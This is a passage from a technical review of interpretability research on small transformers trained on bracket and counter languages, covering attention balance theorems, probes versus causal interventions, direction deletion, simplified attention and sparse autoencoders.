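If the inserted pair doesn't cancel, its contribution grows with *n* while $S$ stays the same. Eventually the pairs determine the direction almost completely, and the two prefixes produce almost the same vector. The network then has to make nearly the same prediction for both, although they require different closing brackets. The only way to avoid this at every length is

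$$a_o v_o + a_c v_c = 0.$$

(Layer normalisation also subtracts the mean, so a sum whose entries are all equal would do as well.)

The value vectors don't depend on which position is reading, but the attention scores do. The equation can therefore hold for every reading position only if the ratio of $a_o$ to $a_c$ is always the same. Taking logarithms gives the balance condition:

$$\left(e_{o,d} - e_{c,d-1}\right)^{\top} W_K^{\top} W_Q \left(e_{x,d_1} - e_{y,d_2}\right) = 0.$$

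Here $e_{t,d}$ is the first layer's output for bracket *t* at depth *d*, and $W_K$ and $W_Q$ are the second layer's key and query matrices. *o* and *c* are an opening and a closing bracket of the same type. The closing bracket has depth $d-1$ because it reduces the depth by one. *x* and *y* are any two closing brackets after which at least one bracket is still open. Only closing brackets matter as query positions, because after an opening bracket the top of the stack is that bracket itself.

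The condition restricts attention very little. It fixes how much more weight an opening bracket receives than its partner, but a head can still divide its attention among pairs in many ways. It may give more weight to square brackets than to round ones, or to deep pairs than to shallow ones, and these weightings may change with the reading position. Uniform attention also meets the condition, because every difference between its scores is zero. Wen and colleagues state as a corollary that a network with uniform attention can solve the task.

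Strictly speaking, stack-like attention violates the condition. Each query gives more weight to brackets at its own depth, so the relative weight of an opening bracket and its partner changes with the query's depth. Yao and colleagues' network avoids the consequences because it uses hard attention, which depends only on the highest score. The theorem also doesn't cover this network, because its first layer passes on position information.

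With an ordinary softmax, the same scores lead to the problem the proof describes. In the worked example of Yao and colleagues' network, the `(` in `([]` received about 82% of the last position's attention. With ten copies of `[]` after the `(`, it receives about 30%, and with a hundred copies, about 4%. Most of the rest goes to the closing square brackets, which have the same depth as `(`. Multiplying all the scores by a large number would delay this decline but not prevent it.

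### Imbalance on strings of limited length

No model trains on infinitely long strings, and few reach exactly zero error, so Wen and colleagues prove an approximate version of the result for the same two-layer networks, using squared loss. If the loss on strings of a given length is low enough, whatever remains when a matched pair doesn't fully cancel must be small compared with the signal from the unclosed brackets.

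The permitted imbalance shrinks as strings get longer, because the errors left by closed pairs add up. Suppose each pair leaves an error of 2% of the size of the signal, always in the same direction. After a dozen closed pairs the total error is 24%, which the feed-forward layer may well tolerate. After 240 pairs it is almost five times as large as the signal. A model can therefore appear perfect on short strings and fail on long ones while using the same algorithm.

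On short strings, sharp stack-like attention can work in place of cancellation. If a head gives closed brackets very little weight, their combined contribution stays small at training lengths, even though the pairs don't cancel. The training data may therefore not favor either method. The theorem is a reason to expect variety among accurate models, but we can't use it to predict how often training will produce each kind.

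The proof also relies on where layer normalisation occurs. Wen and colleagues analyse networks that normalise the attention output before adding it to the residual stream, which restores the small vectors **r**/3 and **r**/10 in the example to full size. If a network normalised only after the addition, the signal from uniform attention would weaken relative to the residual stream as the string grew, and the feed-forward layer would have to detect ever smaller differences. Uniform attention might still work on short strings, but it would no longer be an exact solution at every length.

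### What one weight matrix can reveal

The balance theorem is about attention patterns. Wen and colleagues make a separate argument about weights, based on non-structural pruning, which sets individual entries of the weight matrices to zero. For any target transformer, a much larger transformer with random weights can, with high probability, be pruned to approximate the target. The larger transformer's size needs to grow only polynomially.

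The proof builds on research into the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that large random networks contain small subnetworks that perform well. Given enough random numbers, some selection of them will add up to almost any value. If the numbers are 0.31, −0.72, 0.19 and 0.88, for instance, keeping 0.31 and 0.19 gives 0.50. Wen and colleagues apply this idea repeatedly to approximate each layer of the target by pruning four random layers.

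The large network can be pruned in so many ways that two pruned versions can have exactly the same weights in one matrix and still compute different functions, because their other matrices differ. A researcher who studied only the shared matrix couldn't tell which function a given version computes.

This result is less relevant to trained bracket models than the one about attention. It shows that suitable prunings exist in large random networks, whereas most Dyck experiments use small, trained networks. It also leaves open how much a researcher could learn from several matrices together. Unsurprisingly, a single matrix doesn't determine what a network does, since changing the output layer alone can change every prediction. The theorem generalizes this point to arbitrary target functions and any choice of the shared matrix.

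### What training produced

To see which of the possible networks described by the theorems result from training, Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on strings of fewer than 28 symbols from a Dyck language with two bracket types and a maximum depth of four. Second-layer attention patterns varied widely among models with at least 97% accuracy, and many didn't look like a stack.

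Wen and colleagues also measured how much attention patterns differ between models. For two models given the same string, they summed the squared differences between corresponding attention weights and called the result attention variation. The table gives its average over models from 40 random seeds. For comparison, they also calculated it for randomly generated attention patterns.

| Models compared | Average attention variation |
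|---|---|
| Ordinary training, linear position encoding | 2.20 |
| Ordinary training, no position encoding | 2.27 |
| Random attention tables | 2.85 |
| Fixed minimal first layer | 0.24 |

Wen and colleagues emphasise how close 2.20 and 2.27 are to the random value of 2.85, but the comparison needs some care because the measure reacts strongly to concentrated attention. If two models each put all their attention on a single symbol at every position, and they disagree at only one position, their variation is already 2. Random tables spread their attention more widely, so their score comes from many smaller differences. A value of 2.20 therefore shows that different seeds led to substantially different patterns, but not that trained patterns are almost random. A researcher couldn't have predicted one model's pattern from another's, even though all the models had the same architecture and task.

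The value of 0.24 comes from models whose first layer the researchers had fixed in advance. In these models, different seeds led to similar attention. The balance theorem applies to this setting and permits a wide range of attention patterns, but the trained models covered only a small part of it. Much of the variation under ordinary training may therefore come from differences in what the first layer learns.

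However, in a talk about the work, Wen and colleagues also reported that accurate models with frozen minimal first layers had diverse attention patterns that did not resemble a stack. The two findings are compatible if the patterns vary with the choice of first layer but are mostly similar across seeds that share one. A researcher would then need to know how the first layer represents type and depth before interpreting the attention in the second.

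To test the idea of balance directly, Wen and colleagues added a term to the training objective that penalises imbalance. They then tested the models on strings of 400 to 500 symbols, far longer than any in training. The penalty improved accuracy on these strings. The theory predicts this improvement because strings of that length can contain more than 200 closed pairs, compared with about a dozen in training. A penalty can change a model in other ways too, so the result doesn't prove that better cancellation was the only cause. But it is more informative than the variety of attention patterns, because Wen and colleagues used the theory to improve the models' behaviour where they would otherwise do worse.

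### How far the conclusion reaches

In the title of their paper, Wen and colleagues call transformers "uninterpretable with myopic methods". They reject explanations based on a single component alone, but accept that researchers may still be able to explain a particular model by analysing a circuit, in which several components work together.

Network A in the earlier example would be easy to explain in this way. Its first layer labels each bracket with its type and depth. The second layer sums these labels, adding those of opening brackets and subtracting those of closing ones, and the feed-forward layer reads off the type stored at the current depth. The explanation can be short because it covers the whole route from input to output. A researcher could test it by patching the value vector of the unclosed bracket. The criticism would also not apply to a readable program extracted from the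 entire model.

The results undermine the inference that an accurate model must attend to the stack top, but some models may still rely on that attention. Researchers need to experiment on a given model to learn whether it relies on the attention they observe. For example, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, found two-layer, one-head models that attend almost entirely to the stack top and lose nearly all their accuracy on distant bracket pairs when the researchers block that attention.

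Those models had 20 to 40 bracket types and depth limits of 10 to 18, compared with two types and a limit of four in the experiments by Wen and colleagues. The difference in results might come from the larger number of types, the greater depth or details of training. Nobody has yet varied these one at a time. Wen and colleagues' own findings also depend on the set-up. In their appendices, some results were weaker or different for models with three layers and for prefixes of Dyck strings, which leave some brackets open.

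## Variables that can be read from a bracket model and variables it uses

A probe may read depth from a model that never uses it. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* found the same gap between what can be read and what is used in features from sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into many parts, only a few of which are active at once. Sharma and colleagues tested their bracket models that attend almost entirely to the top of the stack, and report that these models need that attention but not the depth signal. Singh (2026), in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, deleted a depth direction from models of a different bracket language and nearly destroyed their accuracy. Most of the apparent conflict between these two results comes from differences in what the tasks require and what the deletions removed.

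### Three variables in the same models

Sharma and colleagues trained their main models to predict the next symbol on 10,000 strings from Dyck-(20, 10). These two-layer, one-head models have residual-stream vectors of 16, 32 or 64 numbers. The main measure is long-distance accuracy, which covers only closing brackets at least ten positions after their matching opening brackets. The models scored between 98.2% and 100% on new strings.

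The researchers looked for depth, stack top and distance (the number of steps between two symbols in the parse tree). For depth, they fitted a linear regression to the last layer's output vectors. For distance, they trained a linear map so that the straight-line distance between two mapped vectors would match the distance in the tree. For the stack top, they used the second layer's attention weight on the correct position, which required no fitting. In the models of width 64, this weight was between 0.98 and 0.997, whereas equal attention to all positions would give about 0.013. A linear classifier also identified the stack top's type from the final vectors with 100% accuracy.

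Depth and distance were harder to read. The probes' predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth and 0.35 with the true distance. R², the share of the variation that the predictions account for, was 0.44 for depth and −0.17 for distance. A negative value means that always guessing the average would produce smaller errors. Distance is therefore barely decodable in this model, which makes a finding that the model doesn't use it less surprising. Depth was easier to read in four harder settings with more bracket types, deeper nesting or both, where R² ranged from 0.71 to 0.89.

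The team also fitted probes on short or shallow strings and tested them on long or deep ones. Attention to the stack top stayed nearly perfect, while R² for depth and distance fell below zero. Only the probes were tested outside their training range. The model had trained on strings of up to 512 symbols, so we can't infer from this result how it would handle longer ones.

### Deleting directions and masking attention

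To find out whether the model uses depth, Sharma and colleagues deleted the probe's direction from the residual stream. If $u$ is a vector of length one in that direction and $h$ is the activation, the deletion is

$$h' = h - (u \cdot h)\,u.$$

Deleting a direction $u$ sets the component along $u$ to zero and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. Deleting the depth direction had no effect on long-distance accuracy in the harder settings. Deleting two directions of the distance probe also had no effect on it in the main model.

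The intervention on the stack top set the attention score of the correct position to minus infinity before the softmax, so the head had to put all its weight on other positions. This lowered long-distance accuracy by an average of 0.967 across the four harder settings, while masking a random position lowered it by only 0.014. That control is weak because the stack top receives about 98% of the attention weight, so masking a random position usually removes almost none of it.

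The remaining accuracy is about 4.6% with 20 bracket types, 3.3% with 30, and 2.2% and 2.7% in the two settings with 40. These figures are close to the 5%, 3.3% and 2.5% expected from guessing at random among the closing brackets. So without this attention link, the models do no better than chance at choosing the type of a distant closing bracket, and no other route makes up for the loss.

Activation patching shows where in the network the bracket's type reaches the position of the prediction. The researchers changed the type of one opening bracket, kept the cases in which the model then predicted the wrong closing bracket, and copied vectors from the original run into the altered one at five points in the network. Copying the vector at the position of the prediction restored all of the correct answers when done directly after the second layer's attention, and none when done at any earlier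 point.

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the full recovery was certain in advance. After the last attention step, no information moves between positions, so the rest of the network must reproduce the original answer. The evidence comes from the zero recovery before that step, which indicates that the position predicting the closing bracket doesn't hold the type of the matching opening bracket until the second layer's attention.

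Changing a bracket's type does not change any depth, and the depth probe performed the same on the altered strings. The experiment therefore locates the step that retrieves the type, but it cannot show how the head finds the right position, which might depend on depth.

### When a deletion leaves the variable in place

Another experiment in the same study shows how a small effect can mislead. Sharma and colleagues deleted the stack-top direction that their linear classifier had found in the residual stream. This had a much smaller effect than masking the attention, so they concluded that the model uses the stack top in the attention pattern rather than in the residual stream.

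The bracket type must be present in the residual stream, and the output layer must depend on it, because the head's output has to pass through the residual stream to reach the output layer, and replacing a residual-stream vector in the patching experiment restored every answer. The deletion probably failed to remove the type. One direction can separate two bracket types, but 20 types normally occupy many more directions.

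In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) argues that this problem affects single-direction deletions in general. Suppose an activation stores a yes-or-no variable $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and the probe uses the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves $(0, y)$. If the rest of the network reads the first copy, its accuracy collapses, and if it reads the second, its accuracy doesn't change. In both cases a new probe could still read $y$ perfectly. The size of the drop shows which copy the network reads, but not whether it could work without $y$.

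A simple check is to fit a new probe after the deletion. Jiang did this with four-layer transformers trained to output the current depth at every position of a Dyck-2 string. The new probe was 100% accurate, like the original, even though the deletion had reduced the models' accuracy on the task by close to a third.

To remove more of the variable, Jiang used iterative nullspace projection, which repeatedly fits a probe and deletes its direction until no linear probe beats chance. In the Dyck transformers, deleting 32 of the 128 directions this way removed 83% of the accuracy above chance, compared with 4% for 32 random directions. After 100 deletions, a new probe still identified depth correctly 31% of the time, where chance is 9%, but by then deleting the same number of random directions also removed 59% of the accuracy above chance. A variable may also survive in a nonlinear form that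 no linear probe detects.

These models depend on depth because depth is their required output. The experiment is relevant here because of its method. Sharma and colleagues did not test depth or distance with a refitted probe, so their results show only that the predictions don't depend on certain directions, and it remains open whether the models could do without the variables.

### Random directions that do more damage

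The distance probe allowed a more detailed test, because its linear map has 32 dimensions. Sharma and colleagues deleted increasing numbers of its directions from the 64-dimensional residual stream and compared the effect with that of deleting the same number of random directions.

| Directions deleted | Accuracy lost, probe's directions | Accuracy lost, random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.197 |
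| 4 | 0.006 | 0.301 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.485 |
| 16 | 0.316 | 0.625 |
| 32 | 0.458 | 0.751 |

They read the table as evidence that the predictions don't depend on the decoded distance geometry. This is reasonable for small deletions. A random direction overlaps a little with everything the model stores, including the bracket types, whereas the probe's leading directions seem to lie mostly outside those used to compute the output.

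But deleting two or eight directions leaves most of a 32-dimensional probe intact. Deleting 32 removes almost half the accuracy, which is less than random deletion removes but no longer negligible. The standard deviation there is 0.458, as large as the average, so the outcome varied greatly from case to case.

Another experiment suggests that the probes' directions do contribute to the attention. Sharma and colleagues mapped these directions into the second layer's query and key spaces, deleted them there and recomputed the attention weights. Deleting 8, 16 and 32 directions reduced the weight on the stack top by 0.78, 0.82 and 0.89. Keeping only these directions was also harmful, so the head also depends on information the probes had not captured.

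The paper compares these drops with the weak effects of deleting directions from the residual stream, but not with the effects of deleting random directions from the queries and keys. Random deletions did a lot of damage in the residual stream, so a large drop here may partly reflect how easily any deletion disturbs the head.

If the effect holds up against that control, it can be reconciled with the null result for depth. The probes were fitted to the vectors leaving the last layer. By that point the second layer's head has already retrieved the bracket, so deleting depth there cannot change where the head attended. The model could compute depth in its first layer, use it in its second to find the top of the stack, and not need it after that.

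Yao and colleagues' hand-built network works in nearly this way, except that its last feed-forward layer still needs depth to rule out opening brackets at the depth limit. Long-distance accuracy would probably not reflect errors of that kind, because it covers only distant closing brackets. To test the idea, a researcher could take the vector at the predicting position just before the second layer's attention, replace its depth component with that of a shallower prefix, and check whether the head then attends to the unclosed bracket at the new depth.

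### Counter languages

A counter language is one a machine can recognise by raising and lowering a fixed number of counters as it reads. Dyck-1 needs one counter, and Shuffle-k needs k because each of its strings interleaves k Dyck-1 strings, each with its own bracket type, in any way that keeps the order within each.

The string `([)]` is not in Dyck-2, but it belongs to Shuffle-2 because its round brackets form `()` and its square brackets form `[]`. After the prefix `([)`, the round depth is zero and the square depth is one, so the next symbol can be `(`, `[` or `]`, but not `)`.

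Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn (2025), in *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, trained transformers on counter languages and used probes to read the depth for each bracket type. They describe their findings as stack representations, which is compatible with plain counters because a stack of identical brackets contains no information beyond its height.

Singh reports Tiwari and colleagues' results as selectivity, the accuracy of a probe minus that of a control probe trained on scrambled labels. Selectivity was 49 percentage points for Dyck-1 and reached 86 for one of the bracket types in Shuffle-6. A difference this large shows that the activations contain information about depth. It is weaker evidence that the model is organised around a stack because, as Jiang points out, depth is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones. A linear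 probe can read it from any activation that contains those two counts. Tiwari and colleagues did not claim that the models use the information the probes read.

### Deleting depth from a counter model

Singh studied the causal question using one-layer transformers with four heads and a width of 64, trained on strings of 2 to 50 symbols. At every position, the model had to give the complete set of legal next symbols, and it did so perfectly on the validation strings.

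For each bracket type, Singh trained a linear probe to classify the depth. The probe's weights form a matrix with one row per depth, and singular value decomposition gives the single direction that accounts for most of it. Singh deleted this direction from the final vector, just before the output layer. The share of strings on which the model got every prediction right fell to nearly zero, while deleting random directions had no effect.

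The share of individual positions with the correct set fell much less. One mistake makes the whole string count as wrong, so a modest loss per position is enough to make almost every string wrong. If 10% of positions were wrong and the errors were independent, a string with 50 predictions would be entirely correct only about 0.5% of the time ($0.9^{50} \approx 0.005$).

Singh concludes that the stack representation is causally necessary, but the task makes the result less surprising. In Shuffle-k, an opening bracket is always legal, and a closing bracket is legal exactly when the depth for its type is above zero. Because the output layer is linear, the final vector must separate zero depth from positive depth along some direction for each type. A depth probe fitted to the same vector is likely to find a similar direction, and deleting it would then remove the information the output layer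 uses.

Singh also takes the sharp collapse as a sign that no other encoding of depth can compensate. The experiment can't show this, because the output layer has fixed weights and the transformer does not run again after the deletion. A second copy of the depth could exist with no way to affect the answer. Jiang's refitting check would reveal such a copy. Singh leaves interventions inside the network, where later steps could respond, to future work.

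### What could explain the opposite results

| | Sharma and colleagues | Singh | Jiang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Dyck, 20 to 40 types | Shuffle-k, 2 to 8 types | Dyck-2 |
| Trained to predict | next symbol | set of legal next symbols | depth |
| Layers and heads per layer | 2 and 1 | 1 and 4 | 4 and 4 |
| Role of depth in the scored answer | at most indirect | determines it | is the answer |
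| Effect of deleting one depth direction | none on distant closing brackets | almost no string entirely correct | about a third of accuracy lost |

The most obvious explanation is that the tasks differ. Singh deleted depth in Shuffle-k, where the depths for the separate bracket types completely determine the set of legal next symbols, so the output layer has to read them directly. Sharma and colleagues deleted depth in a Dyck language with several types. The output layer hardly needs it there, because depth alone can't determine the closing bracket.

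The two studies also differ in other ways, including the number of layers, the number of bracket types and the measure of accuracy. A fair comparison, which neither study includes, would train the same architecture on Dyck-k and Shuffle-k with the same k, delete depth at the same points, and score both models on closing brackets alone.

Jiang trained some transformers to predict the type of the stack top and others to predict the depth, using identical Dyck-2 inputs. Jiang then probed both groups for the type of the stack top at closing brackets that uncovered an item opened at least eight symbols earlier. The test strings were matched so that the type could not be inferred from the symbol counts or the last four symbols. In the third of four layers, the probe was 96% accurate for the transformers trained on type but only 54% accurate for those trained on depth, where chance is 50%. Whether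 the stack top can be decoded therefore depends on what the model has to predict.

In both groups, deleting a single direction for the variable the model had learned to output removed between 71% and 95% of the transformers' accuracy above chance at the most sensitive layer. The loss varied widely between seeds but did not differ consistently between type and depth. This fits the idea that a deletion reduces accuracy most when it removes the answer itself. It also fits the small effect of deleting the stack-top direction in Sharma and colleagues' models, since one direction holds the whole distinction between two types but not among 20. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by varying only the number of types.

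### Why these models attend to the stack top

No experiment has isolated the reason Sharma and colleagues' models attend to the top of the stack when many of Wen and colleagues' accurate models do not, so the explanations below are conjectures.

A model that lets closed pairs cancel may run out of space, because it has to hold the types and depths of all the unclosed brackets in a single vector. For the two types and four depths in Wen and colleagues' experiments, four numbers could be enough, one for the type at each depth. For 40 types and a depth of 18, a binary code needs six numbers per depth, or 108 in total, but the residual stream has only 64. A network can overlap such codes or pack them more tightly, but then it becomes harder to read one bracket without interference from the others. An attention head that attends to the stack top avoids this problem because it has to deliver only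 one type at a time.

The position of layer normalisation may also matter. Sharma and colleagues' models normalise after adding the attention output to the residual stream, and in such networks uniform attention is no longer an exact solution at every length.

Longer training strings could have the same effect. The strings averaged about 147 symbols, far more than in Wen and colleagues' experiments, so errors in cancellation can add up more. But long strings also make it harder to keep nearly all the attention on one symbol among hundreds, so the overall effect of length isn't obvious.

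The training target is another possible explanation when the comparison includes models that output depth. In the first layer of Jiang's depth-trained transformers, all four heads attend almost evenly to the prefix, with slightly more weight on recent symbols, and counting requires nothing more selective. But the training target can't explain the contrast with Wen and colleagues' models, which also learned to predict the next symbol.

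The task and architecture don't fully determine the mechanism a model learns. When Sharma and colleagues trained a few more models from different random seeds, one reached similar long-distance accuracy with specialised attention in the first layer instead of the second. They leave open how this model works. A first-layer head can't simply look up the stack top in every string, because its queries and keys depend only on each symbol and its position, not on which brackets have already closed.

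The same variation appeared when they trained this architecture on template sentences in which a verb had to agree with its subject despite up to three distracting nouns. Masking the second layer's attention from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy to chance for three of four seeds. In the fourth, some of the information passed through the first layer, and accuracy collapsed only when they masked verb-to-subject attention in both layers.

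## Simplified models and sparse features that miss part of the computation

Researchers sometimes replace a model's hard-to-read activations with something simpler and check that the model still gives the same answers. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, did this with the attention of models trained on bracket strings and found that the simplified models agreed with the originals on some strings but not on others. Sparse autoencoders instead rewrite activations as combinations of a few learned directions. In models trained on formal languages, some of these directions closely match nesting depth or parts of speech but have no visible effect on the model's output.

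### Fewer dimensions for keys and queries

Friedman and colleagues trained two-layer, one-head transformers on 200,000 strings from Dyck-(20, 10). The trained models resemble Yao and colleagues' hand-built network, with a first layer that seems to count depth and a second that attends to the top of the stack. However, the first layer's value vectors also encode each bracket's type and position, which a depth counter doesn't need.

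Friedman and colleagues wanted to know how the second head finds the right bracket, so they simplified its keys and queries, which have 32 numbers each. They collected these vectors from 1,000 training strings, used singular value decomposition to find the directions along which the vectors vary most, and kept only the first few. Alternatively, they clustered the vectors and replaced each one with the centre of its cluster. Both methods suggest that the head matches positions by depth. A third simplification, one-hot attention, doesn't depend on any sample of strings. It leaves the keys and queries unchanged and puts all the attention on the highest-scoring position.

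The researchers measured how often the original and simplified models predicted the same symbol. They also compared the two attention patterns, P and Q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q),$$

where KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The divergence is zero when the patterns are identical.

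The test sets differ in bracket structure, the sequence of opening and closing brackets regardless of type. For example, `([])` and `[()]` have the same structure.

| Test strings | Accuracy of the original | Keys and queries with fewer dimensions | One-hot attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure seen in training, new bracket types | perfect | nearly 100% agreement with four dimensions | close match |
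| New structure, familiar depths | almost perfect | considerable disagreement | close match |
| Greater depths than in training | about 75% | with eight dimensions, fails at depths 11 and 12 where the original succeeds | slightly more accurate than the original |

The reduced keys and queries wrongly suggest that the model fails on strings it handles well, while one-hot attention makes the model look better at great depths than it is. At those depths, the original model may give the correct bracket the highest weight but still make a mistake because it also gives weight to other brackets.

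### What the reduced vectors leave out

One of the strongest directions in the keys and queries encodes whether the depth is odd or even. This feature is easy to obtain from the position number, and it can be enough on simple strings. After `([()`, the depth is two, and `[` is the only opening bracket at an even depth. After `([{()`, the depth is three, and both `{` and the outer `(` are at odd depths, so a head using only this feature could not distinguish them. The simplified heads made errors of this kind on new structures, where they usually attended to a bracket that was too early by an even number of positions.

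Friedman and colleagues offer two explanations. The training sample contains no strings with depth above ten, so the decomposition may drop directions that matter only for deeper strings. Alternatively, a feature may matter for the answer but vary too little to rank among the first few directions.

A result in their appendix favours the second explanation for the new structures. They also tested fresh strings drawn from the training distribution, almost all of which had new structures, because there are nearly 9.7 million possible structures for 30 symbols alone. The results were almost the same as on long strings with new structures, so the simplified models already disagreed with the originals on ordinary strings like those used to fit the simplification. The strings with familiar structures, on which agreement was nearly perfect, were an unusually easy set with at most 30 symbols. Length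 can't fully explain the difference, because agreement was also worse on new structures of up to 32 symbols. A random sample of held-out strings would have exposed much of the problem, though not the failure at greater depths.

The gap also appeared in four-layer models trained on Java functions. Agreement was lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go, but not on more deeply nested Java. It fell most on names that had appeared earlier in the function. Simplifying one head that helps copy such names reduced agreement on them to 75% for Java and to as low as 61% for the other languages. All these experiments simplified a single head at a time, so they don't show how errors would add up across a whole circuit.

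*Position* (2026), a paper on studying how models change during training, recommends testing explanations on inputs where the proposed mechanism and possible shortcuts give different answers. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) did this with 270 classifiers of round brackets in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*. On the training strings, comparing the totals of opening and closing brackets worked as well as checking the nesting. Strings such as `)(`, which have equal totals but incorrect nesting, show which rule a model learned.

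On familiar strings, some heads gave different amounts of attention to positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. Models with such heads usually rejected strings like `)(`, so Li and colleagues, like Kaufmann et al., could predict behaviour on new data from attention on old data. But ablation showed that some of these heads made their models less likely to follow the nesting rule. An attention pattern can therefore reliably indicate which rule a model follows, across many models, without helping a particular model apply that rule.

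Another option is to simplify the model itself. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that reduced attention to less than 0.4% of its connections in models with up to seven billion parameters, with no loss of performance on the original training data. An explanation of the simplified model then describes the model in use, but it may not apply to the original model.

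### How a sparse autoencoder works

A residual stream of 128 numbers may have to represent more than 128 different properties. It can do this with overlapping directions, provided that only a few properties are present at once. This arrangement is called superposition, and a sparse autoencoder is meant to undo it. The autoencoder is a separate network that turns an activation *x* into a longer list of numbers *z*, most of them zero, and then tries to reconstruct the activation:

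$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of *z* is called a latent, and each has its own direction in $W_{\text{dec}}$. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert z \rVert_1,$$

where the second term is the sum of the absolute values in *z* and α determines how strongly large values count against it. A top-k autoencoder has no such penalty and simply keeps the k largest latents. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, prefers the word "latent" to "feature" because researchers still have to establish whether a latent corresponds to anything the model itself represents.

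A good reconstruction doesn't show which latents the network relies on. Suppose three latents have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The activation (2, 1) is twice the first plus the second, but it is also the first plus the third. Both versions are exact and use two latents. The penalty would favour the second version because its values are smaller, even if the network relies on the first. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the general point that several sparse codes can represent an activation equally well, even when the directions are fixed.

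### Features in three artificial languages

In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on languages where they knew which properties to look for. They trained two-layer transformers on Dyck-2, arithmetic expressions and a small grammar resembling English. Over 99% of the strings the transformers generated were valid. The autoencoders had between 128 and 1,024 latents and took the first layer's output as input.

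In the arithmetic language, Expr, each operator comes before its one, two or three operands. A string is complete when the number of expressions still missing reaches 0. This count starts at 1, and a symbol that takes *n* operands adds *n* − 1. For a string made up of a two-operand operator, a one-operand operator, 3 and 7, the count rises from 1 to 2, stays at 2, then falls to 1 and then 0. The English-like grammar has six parts of speech with ten words each. It allows adjectives, conjunctions and adverbs but has no subject-verb agreement.

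Menon and colleagues inspected the latents by hand and measured how closely their activations correlated with proposed descriptions.

| Language | Description of the latent | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Dyck-2 | Depth of 11 or more | 0.924 |
| Dyck-2 | No open bracket of one particular type | 0.925 |
| Expr | Exactly one expression still missing | 0.972 |
| English | Adjective | 0.985 |
| English | Verb | 0.964 |
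| English | Adverb | 0.999 |

The Expr latent is good evidence that a count of missing expressions is available after the first layer. Like a successful probe, it doesn't show that the second layer uses that count, though the paper takes it as strong evidence that the transformer counts missing expressions.

The quality of the autoencoders depended heavily on how the researchers trained them. The researchers measured quality by replacing the activations with the autoencoders' reconstructions and counting how many generated strings were still valid. The table gives averages for top-k autoencoders over all sizes and values of k.

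| What the researchers normalised | Dyck-2 | Expr | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49% | 99.9% | 92% |
| Input only | 50% | 99.8% | 81% |
| Input and decoder directions, with a learned offset | 3% | 69% | 50% |
| Input and reconstruction | 0.1% | 0% | 0.4% |

Autoencoders with the penalty on *z* did far worse. Their best average was 33% for Expr and about 1% or less for the other two languages. Only one of the ten latents the study lists came from such an autoencoder. An average of 49% may combine some good autoencoders with some useless ones. The team looked for features only in autoencoders with accurate reconstructions.

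### Changing the latents

To test whether a latent affects the output, Menon and colleagues set it to a fixed value at every position and ran the rest of the transformer on the altered reconstruction. They tried values from the latent's largest observed magnitude down to the negative of that magnitude.

If the transformer used the Expr latent to detect that one expression was missing, setting the latent high should have made it stop after one more. In the four reported examples, the unfinished strings needed four, one, two and eight more expressions, and the transformer generated the correct number whether the latent was set to its maximum, to zero or to the negative of its maximum. In the model trained on the English-like language, changing the adjective latent had no visible effect on the mix of parts of speech or the share of grammatical sentences.

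These results show that the latents don't control the output on their own. Other latents may carry the same information, so the transformer might still count missing expressions. The measures were also coarse, so a small change in the probability of the next symbol might not alter the number of expressions or noticeably change the share of nouns.

In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) later applied a finer measure to pretrained language models. They deleted latents that respond to a single word and recorded the change in the model's score for that word. The score fell significantly in 178 of the 208 layers they tested, counting each pairing of model and autoencoder separately. But most effects were small. For ordinary nouns, only 13% of deletions changed the score by more than 0.1. With one family of autoencoders, the word returned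 to within twice its original rank 96% to 98% of the time. Cho and colleagues attribute the differences between families to their developers' training methods, since the choice of activation function didn't explain them.

It is therefore too broad to conclude that sparse autoencoder features have no causal effect, but this evidence supports Menon and colleagues' finding that the training method matters. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) provides similar evidence from outside language by comparing 15 sets of autoencoder directions for the same model. All had more effect than random directions, but the effect depended strongly on the random seed, and reconstruction quality didn't predict which sets would work well. The result of a test with one autoencoder may therefore depend more on that autoencoder than on the model.

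### A causal term in the loss

Menon and colleagues proposed making causal effects part of the training objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{caus}}.$$

Rewarding any large change in the output would not help, because the change could be meaningless. They instead used a second token from the same string as a guide. For each token, they took its latents $l_1$ and found the token with the most similar latents, $l_2$. Let *g* be the rest of the computation, from the decoder to the transformer's output scores. The new term is

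$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{caus}} = \text{MSE}\big(g(\lambda l_1 + (1-\lambda) l_2),\; \lambda g(l_1) + (1-\lambda) g(l_2)\big),$$

where MSE is the mean squared error and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. When λ is one half, for instance, latents halfway between those of the two tokens should produce scores halfway between their scores.

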